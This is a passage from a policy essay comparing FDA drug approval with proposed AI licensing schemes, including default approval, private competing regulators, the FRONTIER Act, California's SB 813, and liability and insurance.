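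Carpenter's theory also partly supports the critics. An agency that depends on its reputation has good reason to fear a visible disaster more than an invisible delay, as the Friedmans said. But in Carpenter's theory, concern for reputation can also push an agency to reduce delay. He thinks cancer and AIDS patients changed the FDA's behavior far more than economists' complaints about drug lag did, because the patients made the agency look cruel. And an agency that wants the respect of doctors and scientists can't simply do what companies ask. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review article about Carpenter's book, presents this as a reason to trust regulators despite the danger of capture.

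Carpenter (2024) does not use this history to argue for AI licensing. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he takes no position on whether approval is the best system even for drugs, and says that libertarian opponents of an FDA for AI "may have it right". (Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, supported the research.) He does expect approval to make companies run more experiments, because a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would collect on its own. Whether the extra experiments are worth their cost depends on how useful the results are to everybody else.

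An AI agency would start without the reputation that Carpenter describes. The FDA had inspected food and medicines for three decades before Congress let it keep new drugs off the market in 1938.

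## Could an AI licence avoid the faults found in drug approval?

Critics find five main faults in drug approval: the public blames officials for only one kind of error, reviews are slow, a single agency decides, the costs favor large companies, and the agency's job keeps growing. They have proposed remedies for all five, and most have some equivalent for AI. But several of these remedies release a product before anyone is sure of it, which is reasonable only if somebody can recall it.

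Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* that the problem is the review-and-approval model itself. He says the government creates a review process after a disaster, and it works tolerably until something else goes wrong. Everyone then concludes that the review was too lax. It gets stricter each time, and hardly anyone loosens it, because that looks like not caring about safety.

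One of his examples is the boards that check the ethics of medical research. They worked well for almost 25 years. Then a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and a federal office halted research there and at about a dozen other centers, often over trivial breaches. The surviving institutions hired administrators to make sure they broke no rules. One board wanted patients having a heart attack to read a four-page consent form.

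Crawford admits that building codes, restaurant inspections and driver's licenses seem to have escaped this cycle. Aviation is a harder case for his argument, because the Federal Aviation Administration must approve every type of airliner, and *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But delaying a new airliner causes hardly any deaths, since passengers can fly on the old one. AI is somewhere between airliners and drugs, because people can keep using the old models but may lose whatever the new one would have done for them.

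### Making delay count

Crawford repeats a former FDA official's story about genetically engineered insulin. In the early 1980s the official's team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

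Scott Alexander has suggested giving the FDA more money when it approves drugs, an idea the economist John Cochrane cited favourably in *Adumbrations of FDA* (2021). Such a reward would be risky for AI, because an agency could earn it by approving dangerous models whose harm might not appear for years.

A milder remedy is to include a model's benefits in the test. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would treat safety precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

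Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives but has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 and it fails. No existing test can tell those two risks apart, so the decision would depend on the reviewer's guess. The rule also wouldn't change what officials are blamed for. The FDA already weighs benefits against harms, and its officials still worry about bad press.

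*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a Chinese standard for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The second requirement penalizes overcautious models, but it doesn't address excessive caution among officials. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on quality and cost is unknown.

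### Approval by default

From 1938 to 1962, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Crawford notes that roughly the first 15 years of this system were the golden age of antibiotics, when American death rates fell faster than at any other time in the century. This fall is weak evidence for the deadline, since penicillin would have saved lives under almost any rules.

Thalidomide is a better test of automatic approval. At the time, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, stopped thalidomide by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. A busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. The 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and ended automatic approval.

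The FDA still uses default approval for one step, the start of human trials, which a company can begin 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. The first trials are small and the FDA can stop them at any time, so a mistake at this point does limited harm.

An AI agency could work the same way, with 90 days to object before a company could release its model. Developers would then know the longest possible delay in advance, which they did not in June 2026. But the government's testing center had only about 30 staff that spring. If several companies applied in the same month, some models would be released because nobody had time to look at them. Anthropic's framework doesn't make companies wait at all.

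Some FDA critics would also let Americans buy any drug that a trusted ally has approved. Britain has had a faster route for such drugs since January 2024. Its regulator aims to decide the simplest cases in 60 days but can still reject a drug. Accepting foreign approvals automatically would have been disastrous in 1960, because Canada and many European countries had approved thalidomide. It would also save less time now that most drugs reach the United States first.

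For AI, there are few foreign approvals worth recognizing. China's tests are partly about politics, and no American agency would accept them as proof of safety. Agreeing on common rules could also take a long time. Hadfield and Clark point out that governments began trying in 1992 to harmonize their rules for medical devices and had failed after 20 years.

### Making approval optional

In *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"*, Alexander considers what would happen if libertarians succeeded in abolishing the FDA. Doctors who are sued can now point out that the FDA approved the drug. Without that defense, they might stick to old drugs. Nobody could force companies to run large, honest trials, and many doctors would prescribe whichever drugs came with the best gifts from sales representatives. Private certifiers might replace the FDA in theory, but Alexander sees none that comes close in the dietary supplement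 market, where they are already free to try.

He proposes two smaller changes. Supplement makers can sell natural products with little testing, and he would let them sell synthetic chemicals too. He would also create a class of "experimental drugs" that had passed safety tests but not yet effectiveness tests. Doctors could prescribe these drugs, insurers wouldn't have to pay for them, and their makers could use the sales to fund full trials.

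Alexander calls supplements shockingly safe, which slightly overstates their safety. Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated in 2015 that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year, though at least half the country takes them. Alexander concedes that nobody agrees on which ones work. Japan has had something like his experimental category since 2014, when it began letting companies sell some cell and gene therapies after small trials if they collect better evidence later. Two of the earliest, for heart failure and blocked leg arteries, came off the market in 2024 because the later evidence had not shown that they worked.

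Maxwell Tabarrok's *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA* (2023) proposed making the effectiveness review advisory. The FDA could put a red label on drugs it had not approved and a green one on drugs that had passed its tests, but companies could sell both. The government could pay for trials itself. Tabarrok cited off-label prescribing as evidence that doctors don't need the agency's protection. A reader replied that off-label drugs had at least passed the FDA's safety tests, and accused him of conflating two proposals: abolishing the requirement to prove effectiveness and abolishing the agency's power to block any drug. Tabarrok said he meant only the first.

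The AI equivalent would be a government test whose result a company could publish and then ignore. A label helps a patient decide whether to take a pill, but a published test result would not protect people whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack that used the model, because they never chose to use it.

Alexander's experimental category adapts better to AI. A developer could keep a new model on its own computers and give vetted users access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and collect evidence before releasing it to everyone. This sacrifices little safety if the users are trustworthy, but it gives those users a head start over everyone else.

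### Mistakes that somebody can undo

Approval by default and optional approval both rely on people noticing mistakes and fixing them. With AI, people can do this while a model stays on the developer's computers, but not once someone has downloaded it or used it to start an epidemic.

The rule could therefore depend on the kind of release. If a model had done well in its tests and would stay on the company's computers, the agency's silence could count as approval. If the company wanted to publish the model file, or the tests had found a dangerous ability, it would need explicit approval. Most releases would then have a fixed maximum delay, and an overworked agency could concentrate on the ones that nobody could reverse.

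Eliezer Yudkowsky would reject this because he expects a superintelligence to defeat any test. An ordinary licence would fail in that case too. Whether approval requires an explicit yes or only the regulator's silence matters mainly to people who think AI could do irreversible harm but testers have a good chance of detecting the danger in advance.

### Competing regulators

Hadfield and Clark would break up the single gatekeeper by letting private organizations do most of the regulating. They explain how this might work for the danger that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon:

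1. The government sets a goal, such as high confidence that a model doesn't make such weapons easier for terrorists to produce.
2. A public group of experts licenses several private regulators whose methods look good enough to meet the goal.
3. From a fixed date, every developer of frontier models has to hire one of these regulators and pay its fees.
4. The regulator tests the developer's models and can impose requirements or fines.
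5. A developer that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another.
6. The experts keep checking the regulators' work, and suspend or revoke the license of any that falls short.

Dean Ball, who bases his own plan on Hadfield's work, explains in *Leviathan Waking* that voters and politicians decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, while specialists work out how to test for it. Competition also gives regulators an incentive to work quickly that the FDA lacks, because slow regulators lose customers.

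The scheme works best when the government can measure results. For self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, it can count crashes. Biological attacks are too rare for that. If good regulation kept the chance of an attack at 1 percent a year and a lax regulator let it rise to 3 percent, the lax regulator would still have an 86 percent chance of going five years without an attack, compared with 95 percent for the good one. The experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, so the government would still need the skilled staff it finds hard to hire.

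The regulators may also have too few customers. If eight leading developers shared four regulators, each regulator would have about two customers and would be reluctant to offend either. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models these markets mathematically, considers whether AI companies might buy the regulators.

A similar arrangement has already failed badly in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, private rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage bonds that later collapsed, while taking payment from the bonds' sellers. Hadfield and Clark note that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for their errors. They also cite the 737 MAX, where the government had spent far too little on supervising what Boeing certified for itself. They conclude that private regulators work only as well as government officials supervise them.

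Ball would make the system voluntary. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that passes could not be sued for injury or damage that users cause with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful.

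To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, the commission can revoke that body's license, which removes protection from all its clients. A careful company would therefore avoid a body with careless clients. But if most of the industry used the same body, revoking its license would punish many companies that had done nothing wrong, so officials might be afraid to do it.

### The first laws on private checkers

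States began to adopt parts of these ideas in 2026. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes private verification, reported in April that Virginia had ordered a study. Connecticut's legislature then passed a voluntary pilot program. California went further with SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state until 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one.

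An earlier version might have protected certified developers from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. California has therefore adopted Ball's private bodies without the liability protection that was supposed to attract companies to them. OpenAI called the state's new laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement, CIO Dive reported.

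The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks of the largest developers. At least every six months, verifiers would send the same report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalty is better targeted than Ball's because it falls on the verifier that missed the danger. The bill would still license verifiers, not models. Nobody yet knows whether any of these private bodies will be willing to fail a company that pays it.

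### Liability and insurance

As an alternative to approval, Crawford prefers making companies pay for the harm they do. In the early 20th century, new laws made it easier for injured factory workers to get compensation. He says factories then invested in safety and eventually cut injuries by about 90 percent. The laws probably weren't the only cause, since machines and working conditions were changing too. Factory accidents were also common enough for owners to soon learn what they cost and which precautions worked, but an AI developer can't learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

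Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of AI. He compares a developer to someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the owner should pay for everything anyone ever does with it. Phone companies don't have to compensate victims of phone scams. The spring comparison leaves out how much control a developer has. Unlike the spring's owner, a developer can train a model to refuse a request and cut off a customer who keeps trying.

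Ball's evidence from medicine is stronger. By the 1980s, lawsuits were threatening the supply of vaccines by making insurance too expensive or hard to get. Congress set up a separate compensation program, which he says delivers about 85 percent of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary lawsuits.

Mandatory insurance has a longer record in nuclear power. Since 1957, American reactor owners have had to carry private insurance, and they now also share the cost of any accident too large for one policy. Together these arrangements cover about $16 billion. They easily covered the claims and legal costs of Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million. A similar fund for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But a fund of the same size would cover only 0.3 percent of the $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagines, and insurers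 have no record of such attacks to base prices on.

### Sparing small companies

The FDA waives its application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug, but this helps only a little because the trials cost far more. AI laws usually exempt small developers altogether. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only if a company has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. A company that had spent $9 billion would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

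The government could instead pay to test small developers' models. This would not leave a gap in safety, and testing a few dozen models a year might cost taxpayers little compared with the damage that one bad release could do.

### Keeping the job small

Milton Friedman wanted to curb the FDA's growing power by repealing the effectiveness requirement. Legislators writing an AI licensing law can try to keep the regulator's job narrow from the start. Ball would give his commission no general power to make rules. He fears that lawyers, doctors and teachers would otherwise lobby it for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI's work.

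The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines much as the state laws do. Officials can raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but can't lower it. This prevents the agency from gradually extending its control to the whole industry. But if better training methods make smaller models dangerous, officials will have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

Even clear limits may not last. The National Environmental Policy Act requires detailed statements only for "major" federal actions. Crawford says opponents of projects kept suing agencies over omissions until even minor actions needed a statement. Early statements ran to fewer than ten typed pages, while those finished between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586, excluding appendices. An AI law would therefore also have to limit who can sue for more tests.

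The rules could also expire unless Congress votes to keep them. The FDA's fee program has this kind of deadline. Congress has renewed it every five years since 1992, and has often used the renewal to give the agency more to do.
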